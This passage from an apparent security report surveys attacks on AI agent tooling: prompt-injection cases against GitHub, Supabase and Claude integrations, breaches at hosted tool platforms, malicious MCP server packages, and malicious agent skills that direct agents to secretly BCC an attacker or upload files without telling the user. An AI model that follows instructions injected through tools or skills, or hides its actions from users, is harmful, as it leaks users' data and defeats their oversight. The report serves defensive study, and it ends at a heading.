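LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, which seems too high for an attack that needs a particular pair of tools and a vaguely worded request from the user. The company calls the attack "zero-click", as OX Security did with Windsurf, but here the victim has to give Claude the task. Its figure of more than 10,000 affected users doesn't show how many had both a calendar connection and a tool that runs commands.

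Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company said that it "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which local servers to install and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the attack requires the victim to have allowed the tools to run without prompts. LayerX reported that no confirmation prompt appeared but did not mention such a setting. LayerX researcher Roy Paz replied that AI companies ask for deep access to people's data but don't see themselves as responsible for its security.

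### Who could have prevented the leaks

Invariant Labs calls the problem architectural rather than a flaw in GitHub's code, and argues that GitHub alone cannot fix it with changes to the server. GitHub's server can block this particular attack in Lockdown mode, but the mode makes the server considerably less useful.

Others blame the permissions. A commenter in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* argued that anyone who gives a model a credential should expect it to do everything the credential allows. GitHub lets users limit an access token to a single repository, and a token limited to the Pacman game's repository would have prevented the agent from accessing the private ones. Invariant Labs objects that fixed token permissions often hinder the agent. It proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce.

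The client could also ask the user before each step. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking what the agent is about to do. But even an attentive user might have missed the WhatsApp theft. In Cursor's confirmation box, the message appeared to say only "Hi" because the stolen text was far to the right, out of view.

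In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% refused, Willison reports in the collected posts. Anthropic estimated that auto mode, its automated replacement for most of these requests, would have blocked 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans, but a 13.6% refusal rate still makes human approval a poor main defence.

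A stricter client would separate the model that reads tickets from the model that can query the database, with ordinary code controlling what passes between them. A Hacker News commenter proposed this for the Supabase case and noted that Cursor, which had a single context for everything, could not do it. Supabase recommends a design of this kind, called CaMeL, to companies that control the whole system.

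Models differ widely in how often they follow injected instructions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test of agents doing office work, found in November 2026 that attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.0% against both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5, and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, however, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and two other Claude models in auto mode. The two tests used different attacks and software around the model, so neither gives a general failure rate.

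An attacker can submit a hundred tickets as easily as one, so even a 2% success rate would be too high for an agent that can read every customer's keys. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Permissions are the more dependable control because they limit the loss whatever the model does. Users can set them, but server developers choose the defaults and are better placed to foresee that a support ticket might contain instructions. Leaving read-only mode off by default is hard to justify for a server that its own maker considers unsafe on live data.

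### Why few of these attacks have a CVE number

The GitHub attack doesn't fit well into a CVE record because the server had no faulty line of code, and the result depended on the model, the user's token and the approval settings. If the vendor also considers the behaviour the user's responsibility, it has little reason to request a CVE number. BeyondMachines notes that the Claude Desktop Extensions case doesn't have one, and PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI* lists the Atlassian case as an exercise with no linked CVEs.

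Errors in the surrounding software do get CVE numbers. For example, CVE-2026-48529 is a bug in GitHub's Lockdown mode with a score of 6.0. The CVE catalogue has no entry for the attack that Lockdown mode was meant to stop. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026), a server shared by several people checked permissions with the first user's credentials, even when somebody else made the request. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that text from untrusted outsiders could then reach the model.

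OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) describes a WhatsApp server with a local component that accepted requests without a login, much like the old MCP Inspector. The flaw has a severity score of 7.7.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used text in GitHub issues and pull requests to steal credentials from three companies' agents. Anthropic rated the severity of its case 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of them published an advisory or a CVE, so security scanners could not warn people who still used the vulnerable versions.

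Some prompt injection attacks receive CVE numbers. The Slack attack on Cursor has one because Cursor ran a new command before the user could refuse it, a flaw its developers could correct. Hive Security describes another, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711, score 9.3), in which an email made Microsoft's Copilot send out a company's files. Whether an attack gets a number depends partly on the vendor's policy, so a count of CVE records will understate this kind of attack by an unknown amount. Attacks without a number also cannot appear on CISA's list of exploited flaws.

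### Whether attackers have used these methods

There is no public report of a real victim of the GitHub, Supabase, Atlassian, Claude Desktop Extensions or WhatsApp attacks. Invariant Labs says it found its GitHub attack "in the wild", but the account it describes was its own test account. Supabase stated in September 2025 that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. The company has an interest in saying so, and a victim might never notice, because the agent's queries would look like the developer's own. Asana did expose customers' data in 2025, but the cause was different.

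Attackers do use indirect prompt injection elsewhere. In April 2026 Google published a study of injected instructions on the public web. According to passages in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, a small number were meant to make an AI system send out data, in one case the user's password file and login keys. Google saw no significant use of the data theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. The study did not cover social media, and a scan of public web pages would not find instructions in a private support ticket.

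By summer there were signs of more serious interest from attackers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

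## Exposures and breaches at hosted tool platforms

The injected instructions in the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations could reach only what one user's credentials allowed. A company that runs an MCP server for all its customers has access to all their data, so one mistake or one stolen credential can expose thousands of accounts. Several such companies reported exposures or break-ins between June 2025 and November 2026, and in some cases attackers took customers' credentials.

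### Why shared hosting concentrates risk

Ana's filesystem server runs on her laptop and can open only the files she can open. A flaw in its code affects everyone who installed it, but an attacker must reach each machine separately. A hosted server answers all customers, often from a single process, so it must identify the customer behind each request and return only that customer's data. If this check fails, one customer's ordinary question can return another's data, even if nobody is attacking the server. The bug in GitHub's Lockdown mode was of this kind.

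Operators also hold credentials that give access to many customers' accounts and machines. One administrative token may control every machine on the platform, and one database may hold the tokens the platform uses to act for each customer on other services. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, argues that holding so many credentials in one place makes hosting platforms valuable targets. It also found that most servers log in to other services with fixed API keys instead of OAuth tokens. These keys usually stay valid for a long time and are harder to restrict, so a thief can do more with them.

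Hosting does have one security advantage, in that the operator can repair the server for everyone at once. Months after Anthropic corrected the PostgreSQL package's source code, the vulnerable package still had thousands of downloads a week. Updating a hosted server with the same flaw would have protected all its users immediately.

### Asana's month of possible cross-customer access

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let customers' AI applications read and change their projects. On 4 June it discovered a bug, apparently present since the release, that could show one customer's data to another.

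Asana's notice to customers, quoted by UpGuard (2025), covers "projects, teams, tasks, and other Asana objects" that the MCP user had permission to see. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* adds that this could include discussions and uploaded files. Asana said that about 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers were affected. According to UpGuard, Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server, so the figure probably counts customers whose data could have been exposed. The number whose data somebody else received may be much smaller.

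Asana took the server offline the day it found the bug and restored service on 17 June. The status entries in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) record a 12-day outage that began on 5 June. Asana described the outage as "maintenance" for the first 11 days and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers.

Asana stated that the exposure was "not a result of a hack" and that nothing indicated that other users had viewed the data. The first statement is plausible, but the second offers little reassurance, because a model could have included another company's task in an answer without the user noticing where it came from. Asana also asked customers to review what they had accessed and delete anything that wasn't theirs, which suggests that it could not rule out that some had received other customers' data. Customers could request logs to check for themselves.

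### From a build setting to 3,000 servers at Smithery

Smithery is a registry that also hosts the MCP servers listed in it. A developer submits the code, and Smithery turns it into a Docker image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. The developer therefore supplies instructions that Smithery's own build machine carries out. In June 2025 GitGuardian's researchers found that they could use such a submission to take control of the platform:

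1. The researchers submitted a harmless-looking server with a configuration file. One setting in this file names the folder that the build should copy.
2. Smithery did not check that the folder was inside the submitted project. The researchers named the folder above it, which turned out to be the home folder of the account that ran the build.
3. Their build instructions sent a list of the copied files to an address they controlled. The list included Docker's login settings, and a second build retrieved that file.
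4. The file contained a token for fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's servers. Smithery needed the token only to store finished images, but it also gave control over the machines.
5. With the token, the researchers listed 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and ran a command on one with full administrator rights.

The first mistake is path traversal, which also affected the official filesystem server. The researchers could not use it to copy the whole disk, because the build account had to be able to read everything in the chosen folder. The token's excessive permissions were the more serious mistake. If the token had allowed only image storage, the researchers could not have used it to run commands on customers' servers. GitGuardian partly blames fly.io's design, which makes this error easy by using one type of credential for both storing images and running commands.

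The researchers then recorded network traffic to one hosted server and found a client's Brave Search API key in a request. An attacker could have repeated this on the other servers and collected keys from thousands of users. A hijacked server could also have returned injected instructions to every model that called it.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June, three days after finding it, and Smithery acknowledged the report the same day. Smithery replaced the token and released a partial fix on 14 June, then completed the fix on 15 June. This was much faster than Anthropic's repair of the git server, and users did not have to install anything. GitGuardian published its account in October and reported no evidence of exploitation, but did not explain how anyone had checked. SC Media's *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* counts the servers the token could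 access, none of which is known to have been attacked.

### The theft of Drift's stored tokens

In August 2025 customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that many companies have on their websites, suffered the kind of attack that GitGuardian had warned could happen to Smithery's customers. Drift, which belongs to the sales software company Salesloft, is not an MCP server, but it stored the same kind of credential. It held OAuth tokens for the services that companies had connected to it, such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records.

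According to Salesloft's later account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open further systems. Salesforce had no flaw to repair, since the requests carried valid tokens.

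Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the theft of data began. The case also shows the limits of OAuth, which GitGuardian prefers. An operator can revoke OAuth tokens quickly, but a thief can use them until the operator notices the theft.

Attackers used much the same method in June 2026 against Klue, a market intelligence company. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed sales data belonging to Klue's customers, including several security companies.

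### The Composio breach

Composio runs a hosted platform that connects AI agents to services such as GitHub and Gmail. On 21 May 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had broken into its systems. Its incident notice lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, 12 for Gmail and one or a few for each of about two dozen other services (Composio, 2026). Some of these were the company's own test accounts. The leaked connections were about 0.3% of all active connections, which implies that the platform had well over a million.

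Composio used an internal AI agent tool to monitor its systems and report failed connections. After many attempts, the attacker gained control of this tool and used it to reach the automated systems that repair those connections. The attacker then registered malicious tool definitions and eventually ran code in the environment where Composio executes customers' tools. The notice also describes the theft of employees' Gmail tokens, which let the attacker open emailed login links and enter some of the company's secondary systems.

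*The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) says the attack began with an employee's Gmail token, while Composio says the attacker first got in through the monitoring tool. Kapoor also counts 5,241 API keys as stolen, along with the GitHub tokens, but Composio wrote only that the attacker "likely had access" to a cache holding those keys. Composio is the better source on both points, although its investigation was still under way.

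Composio revoked access for about 100 services and deleted every Composio API key created before 23 May, which broke applications whose developers had not replaced their keys in time. It could not revoke most of the API keys that users had entered for other services, so those users had to replace them. Mintlify, a business customer of Composio, disabled the affected features and found no sign of compromise in its own systems. Hyperagent, another business customer, switched off all its Composio connections by 23 May, although it had no confirmation that anyone had misused a token, according to its *Composio Security Incident* (2026).

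### A break-in through Mittwald's MCP server

The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers manage their websites through an AI assistant. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that in autumn 2026 an attacker used a flaw in this server to read the session tokens of customers who had used it. A session token shows a website that a user has already logged in, so anyone who has it can get into the account without the password. Mittwald confirmed that the attacker had compromised 56 customer projects.

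According to the company's timeline, reproduced by Cornelißen (2026) in *Mittwald*, the attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then spent several days behaving like an ordinary customer and opening test accounts. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November, blocked the account and shut the server down. Cornelißen advises everyone who used the server from 27 October onward, a larger group than the owners of the 56 projects, to replace their keys and passwords.

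The Mittwald breach is much stronger evidence of attacker interest in MCP than the demonstrations are, because the company confirmed that someone broke in through an MCP server and harmed its customers. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that the flaw could have been in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries.

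Mittwald believes the attacker used AI, because only seconds passed between some steps that would take a person much longer. Composio also cited the attacker's speed and knowledge of its systems as signs of AI assistance. Speed is poor evidence, since ordinary scripts are fast too. Martin asked Mittwald how it had distinguished AI from a script and got no immediate answer. Companies that have just been breached also have a reason to describe the attacker as unusually capable.

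Another breach that an operator confirmed in November 2026 involved an internal MCP server. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) describes a server in the test environment of Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company. The server required no login and had administrator rights over that environment's whole group of machines. The attacker later used stolen machine credentials to reach parts of the live system and queried a database containing customers' names and email addresses. Although the server was internal, its broad permissions made it dangerous in the same way as Smithery's token.

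### What operators disclose

An operator's notice is usually the best source for when an incident happened and which customers it affected, because only the operator can read its logs. Composio's count by service and Mittwald's day-by-day timeline are more precise than anything an outsider could have produced. But early notices often understate the damage. When Salesloft announced a "security issue" on 20 August 2025, it asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not disclose the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft also indicated at first that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, Google found that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

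Operators tend to disclose less about causes. Asana cited a bug in its code and offered a full post-mortem on request. Salesloft said the attack started with its GitHub account but did not explain how the attackers got into it, according to CyberScoop. Without knowing the cause, other companies can't check whether they have made the same mistake.

Operators can seldom prove that nobody accessed the data. "No evidence of access" may mean that somebody has checked a complete log of every read, or only that the logs are incomplete. On 6 November Mittwald said it could detect no further activity by the attacker. Six days later, a second attack led it to shut down its customer portal and remote access again. The statement may have been accurate when it was made, since it described only what Mittwald's scans had found.

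Composio published 24 internet addresses that the attacker had used and the hours in which customers should look for suspicious activity on GitHub. Customers could then check the company's account of the attack against their own logs.

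## Malicious tool server packages

At Mittwald and Chainstack, attackers broke in through legitimate MCP servers that the companies had built. Other attackers publish their own servers and wait for people to install them. Some of these packages do harm through the tool's normal function, such as an email server that also sends each message to its publisher. Others use the MCP server as bait to get people to install ordinary malware, often a password stealer.

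### A blind copy of every email

Postmark, a service owned by ActiveCampaign, sends emails such as receipts and password resets on behalf of applications. It keeps the code of an official MCP server on GitHub, but in September 2025 it had not yet published that server on npm. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports that a developer using the name phanpak published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm on 15 September. The developer had copied Postmark's code, and the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every outgoing email.

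Suppose Ana asks her assistant to email an invoice. The model writes a tool call with the client's address, a subject and the text. In simplified form, the server then sends this to Postmark:

```json
{
  "To": "client@example.com",
  "Bcc": "publisher@example.net",
  "Subject": "Your invoice",
  "TextBody": "..."
}
```

The server's code adds the `Bcc` line after the model has written the call, so neither the model nor Ana sees it. If the assistant asks Ana to confirm the call, the confirmation box shows the right client and invoice. Restricting the server's network access would not have helped either, because Postmark delivered the copy. The copies did leave traces in customers' email logs.

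The security company Koi found the line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed continued to forward email. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world.

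Postmark stated that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that its service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. The package has an entry in a database of malicious software, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), but Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists no CVE number.

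### What the download count measures

Koi estimated that the developer was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from a measured 1,500 downloads a week, then assumed that 20% were in active use, that these 300 were separate organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

The Hacker News (2025) gives the package's total downloads as 1,643. The package had been on npm for about ten days when Koi published its report, so Koi's figure of 1,500 weekly downloads covers nearly all of that total and does not show that the package gained 1,500 new users every week.

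A download count records how often programs fetched the package from npm. A developer who installs it on two machines adds two downloads, and an automated build may add one every time it runs. Mirrors and security scanners also fetch new versions, and this package had 16 versions in three days. The total includes downloads of the clean versions, which did not copy email. The count can also miss users, because a company may download a package once and distribute it internally. The number of victims could therefore be higher or lower than the download count, and neither Koi nor Postmark named any victims.

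Koi also wrote that every one of the weekly downloads was "still compromised", which contradicts its own assumption that only a fifth were in use. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reported that the backdoor had forwarded emails "for months", but by the published dates, the harmful version came out eight days before Koi's report. The package had first appeared only two days before that version, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's description of a tool that developers had come to trust as part of their daily work. The theft was still serious for anyone who used version 1.0.16, since a single password reset email can be enough to take over an account.

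### Impersonation and stolen accounts

NopalCyber's *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025) correctly calls the package an impersonation, but also says the publisher's account "was compromised". Neither Koi nor Postmark reports that anyone broke into the account, and Koi treats the developer who published the clean versions as the person who added the malicious line.

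The distinction affects what users should do. When an attacker takes over a real developer's account, the developer can recover it and release a clean version, and the older versions are usually safe. But Postmark had not released any version of this package and could not publish a fix under that name.

npm gives a package name to whoever registers it first. In June 2026 somebody used this to imitate the official GitHub server, `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) describes the imitation, `mcp-server-github`, which sent out the machine's name, current folder and other details when installed. Only the owner of a scope, the part of the official name before the slash, can publish under it. This protects users who know which scope belongs to the real maker, but a scope can also mislead, and one later campaign published under `@copilot-mcp`.

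### Shells hidden in command tools

Days after the Postmark report, Koi and the security company Checkmarx each found a malicious server called `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`. It let an AI assistant run commands on the user's computer, as advertised. From version 1.0.6, released on 30 September 2025, it also opened a reverse shell, which let an attacker run commands there.

The package contained two of these shells. npm started one during installation, so a developer who installed the package only to look at it was exposed. The other started with the server and stayed connected while the server ran. Koi points out that the second would still work against users who block installation scripts.

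Koi describes the original version, from 6 September, as completely legitimate, but Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert* reports that older versions ran any command they received without checking the sender. It concludes from the account's details and the timing that the publisher had planned the attack from the start. It advises blocking every version, which is the safer course. Checkmarx reported the package to npm on 1 October, and npm removed it.

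Korolevski (2025), in *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, reported three more packages whose shells connected to the same internet address. The packages had about 1,600 downloads in total from PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Their README stated, in Chinese, that the server connects to a specified address when it starts. Korolevski suggests that the attacker disclosed this to make the connection look innocent. Someone testing the technique might also have disclosed it, but either way users would have given a stranger control of their machines.

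### A copied server for health data

In February 2026 the security company Straiker reported a fake version of a server for the Oura Ring, which tracks sleep and other health data. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes it to SmartLoader, a malware operation that had previously targeted people looking for pirated software. The attackers copied the source code of a genuine project by Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, and added a disguised script to the download. The script scheduled itself to run again under the name of an audio driver and installed StealC, a program that steals saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

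The attackers also got their server listed on MCP Market, a public registry, exploiting the same weakness that OX Security had tested with its harmless submission. Straiker gives no count of victims.

Straiker's evidence for the malware is stronger than its evidence about the people connected to it. Straiker calls five accounts that copied a clean version of the project fake because they were created recently and had similar activity. It also calls Korbak's absence from the list of contributors a "smoking gun". But GitHub builds that list from a project's commit history, so an author can be missing because somebody copied the files without the history.

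SmartLoader expanded this approach over the following months. Island, which makes a web browser for companies, later confirmed about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as MCP servers or agent skills. In its tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up malicious repositories without being given a link, so a user who asks an assistant to find a tool can end up with a malicious one.

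### A worm that installed its own server

Later in February, researchers described SANDWORM_MODE, an npm worm (malware that spreads itself). According to Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, the worm's packages imitated the names of popular ones such as `claude-code`. Once running, the worm placed an MCP server in a hidden folder and added it to the settings of any assistant it found from a list that included Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf, so the victim did not have to look for an MCP server.

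This server offered tools with ordinary-sounding names such as `index_project`. CyberInsider reports that they contained hidden instructions for the assistant to collect login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets without informing the user. The worm then sent out these secrets along with those it had stolen directly, which included API keys for nine language model providers.

The worm already ran with the user's permissions and could read the same files itself, so the prompt injection gave it little new access. The injection may have been meant to hide the worm's activity from security software, since a trusted assistant would be opening the files. The server could also stay in the assistant's settings after the developer deleted the original package.

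SC Media reports that Socket, the security company that first described the worm, thought its makers were still testing it, partly because one component was switched off. Field Effect counts at least 19 malicious packages, all of which npm and GitHub have since removed.

### The Apex packages

An October 2026 campaign went further into the agent itself. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes Apex Accelerator, a fake investment programme that offered founders of cryptocurrency startups money and free credits for Claude and Gemini. It asked some of them to run its "due diligence" tool, the npm package `@apexacc/cli`. The group also appeared at a large industry conference in Singapore to look genuine.

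The package was a working coding agent. KIberblick's *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* (2026) reports that 1,351 of its 1,363 files were identical to those of Oh My Pi, an existing agent. The other files made three changes:

- They replaced the address and key for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The agent's requests went to the attackers' server instead, with the user's prompts, the files the agent had read and the results of its tools.
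- They added a remote MCP server to the agent's settings, through which the attackers could put their own tool descriptions and instructions into every prompt.
- They turned off approval of tool calls.

In a test by the security company Elastic, the attackers received the contents of a local file after the agent read it once. Anyone who receives an agent's model requests can write the responses, including tool calls, which this agent would run without asking for approval. The attack resembles the Claude Code flaw that let a project redirect requests and expose an API key, but this attack needed no flaw because the program itself was malicious.

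A companion package, `@apexacc/audit`, posed as an MCP server with 18 tools for checking the security of cryptocurrency software. Elastic found that all 18 returned invented results, so a startup that relied on them could have released a product with real flaws. The campaign also installed a backdoor on Macs and a password stealer on Windows.

Earlier packages from the same group had attacked during installation. OSV's *MAL-2026-12314* (2026) describes one that asked Mac users for an administrator's password and then ran a script from the attackers' server. The October version attacked only when somebody started the agent, so checking its installation script would not have revealed the attack. Elastic published its report on 12 October, and `@apexacc/cli` was still on npm four days later but gone by 19 October. A search of a machine for the July packages would need to cover two spellings,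 because The Hacker News lists `@apexfdn/apex` while OSV's *MAL-2026-11121* (2026) has `@apexfnd/apex`.

### Malware that runs before the first tool call

On 26 November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported an operation it calls MIOU. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two of its servers, which posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. Both exchanges give traders points that may later earn them free tokens, and the servers offered to check a user's points. The attack on a Windows user went like this:

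1. The user copies the server from GitHub and adds it to the settings of an agent such as Claude or Cursor.
2. The agent starts the server as a local process.
3. The server's main function immediately starts a hidden task in the background. In Apiiro's test, this task began downloading the malware after about 18 seconds.
4. The malware steals saved passwords and wallets. A second program watches the clipboard, and when the user copies a cryptocurrency address, it substitutes one of the attackers'.

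The hidden task runs even if the model never calls a tool. Many agents ask the user to approve tool calls, but by then the server is already running with the user's permissions, so a user who refused every call would still be infected. To avoid infection, the user would have to refuse to start the server, but a prompt at that stage would show only an ordinary command to run a Python program that the user had just chosen to add.

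The attackers worked hard to make their projects look popular. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on them, 1,222 seemed to belong to a batch of fake accounts. A bot made the projects look active by producing nearly all the recorded code changes. One of the operation's projects came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches that Apiiro tried.

The clipboard program's 23 wallets had received about $49,900 from the whole operation since February, at mid-November prices. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) counts 36 live repositories, including trading bots and wallet tools, and only two were MCP servers. Nobody has shown how much of the money, if any, came through those two. Victims could have lost more than the 23 wallets received, because the password stealer could give the attackers access to other wallets. GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by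 the day of the report, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

### Which defences would have worked

| Package or campaign | What it did | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | Copied every email to the publisher | Abuse of the tool's function |
| Command servers on npm and PyPI | Opened a shell for the attacker | Ordinary malware |
| Fake Oura server | Installed a password stealer | Ordinary malware |
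| SANDWORM_MODE | Stole keys directly and through the assistant | Both |
| `mcp-server-github` | Sent out details of the machine | Ordinary malware |
| Apex | Redirected the agent's requests, faked audits and installed malware | Both |
| MIOU | Installed a password stealer and a clipboard program | Ordinary malware |

Most of these attacks would have worked almost as well inside a fake game or video player. Familiar defences therefore help, above all a sandbox that stops the server from reading the browser's saved passwords or contacting unknown addresses. Scanning packages on npm and PyPI also helps, although it would have missed MIOU, which spread only through GitHub.

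A sandbox would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because the server needed only the access that any email tool has. Comparing the package with Postmark's published code would have exposed the extra line. Postmark's documentation also did not mention an npm package, which was a warning sign.

Pinning the configuration to version 1.0.15 would have protected users from version 1.0.16. An entry without a version number, like Ana's, could have fetched 1.0.16. But pinning doesn't protect users when the first copy they install is already malicious, as with the MIOU servers.

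## Malicious agent skills and plugins

Attackers also publish malicious agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025, and Codex CLI and Gemini CLI support them too. By January 2026, two public registries listed more than 98,000 skills.

### Instructions the agent is supposed to follow

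The main file in a skill is called `SKILL.md`. One that writes Ana's invoices might look like this:

```markdown
---
name: invoices
description: Write and send invoices to clients
---
1. Ask for the client's name and the amount.
2. Run `python scripts/make_invoice.py`.
3. Email the result to the client.
```

When Ana asks for an invoice, the agent adds the skill's instructions to the model's context and follows them. An attacker who hides instructions in an MCP tool's description or results has to hope the model will obey them. An attacker who writes a skill doesn't need to hide anything from the model, because the model is supposed to follow the skill's instructions.

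The script in step 2 runs on Ana's machine with the agent's permissions. A local MCP server also runs with the user's permissions, so skills differ only from remote MCP servers in this respect, although *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a difference from MCP as a whole. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

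Liu and colleagues found an email skill that instructed the agent to put an attacker's address in the BCC field and added, "Do NOT mention in conversation - just include it". Because the model writes the address into the tool call, a user who checks each call could notice it, but a scanner that reads only code would miss the instruction. The `postmark-mcp` package instead added an attacker's address in code, after the model had written the email.

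Another skill was a copy of a genuine one for PowerPoint files, with three added lines that told the agent to run a "backup" script. The script uploaded the user's file to an outside server.

### How researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills

Liu and colleagues narrowed down the skills in four steps:

1. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that list skills found on GitHub without vetting them.
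2. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects API keys. They also had a language model, GPT-5.2, look for manipulative instructions. This flagged 4,287 skills.
3. They ran each flagged skill for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container that held fake API and SSH keys, and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address.
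4. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 separately. They counted a skill as malicious only if both thought it at least probably was, which left 157, or 0.16% of the collection.

Most of the 605 skills rejected in the last step were harmless tools, such as password managers and security testing programs, that do risky-looking things for good reasons.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher. The researchers checked 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that they had not confirmed, and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. At that rate, the whole group would contain about 80 more. They classed another 93.2% as having triggers, such as a date or a type of machine, that the test had not set off. If all skills with such triggers were malware, the registries would have held more than 3,800 additional malicious skills, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that most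 of the 605 rejected skills were harmless. The researchers also ran only a small sample of the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, as part of a later accuracy test.

In that accuracy test, the method had a precision of 99.6%, meaning that almost every skill it flagged as malicious was malicious. But the malicious examples in the test came from the 157 skills the researchers had already confirmed, so the test could not reveal mistakes in that set. Running a skill also shows what it does, but not why somebody published it. The altered PowerPoint skill, for example, was called "Full Upload Injected PPTX", which is an odd name for an attacker to choose, so it may have been a security test.

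### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues divide most of the malicious skills into two types. The 110 "data thieves" download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials. The 16 "agent hijackers" override the agent's instructions, for example by forbidding it to ask the user questions. Eight skills do both and 23 do neither. Six of those 23 misuse features of the agent software, and one of the six sent every request meant for Claude through an attacker's server, much as the Apex packages did with requests to OpenRouter.

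One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills. Each imitated a different brand, but all shared the same 26 lines of text, including a promise that the user's credentials "are never transmitted". They also installed a script from an outside server.

The researchers found that skills which run outside code seldom also override instructions, and they infer that attackers follow two strategies. Their statistical test treats 85 near-copies from one publisher as independent cases, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Without that publisher's skills, 25 to 35 skills that steal data would remain, compared with about 15 that hijack agents.

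The researchers also report that 84% of the harmful elements were in `SKILL.md`, and describe this as a natural-language attack surface. But the 84% includes lines that tell the agent to download and run a program. By the researchers' own classification, only a third of the harmful elements manipulated the agent through instructions. A scanner therefore has to read `SKILL.md`, but much of what it should look for there is ordinary commands.

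The registries had removed 147 of the 157 skills by the time the researchers submitted their paper, and later removed the rest. Liu and colleagues take this as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, but it is fairly weak evidence, because a registry loses little by removing a reported listing. Both registries list code stored on GitHub, so removing a listing deletes neither the code nor the copies that users have installed.

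### The ClawHub counts

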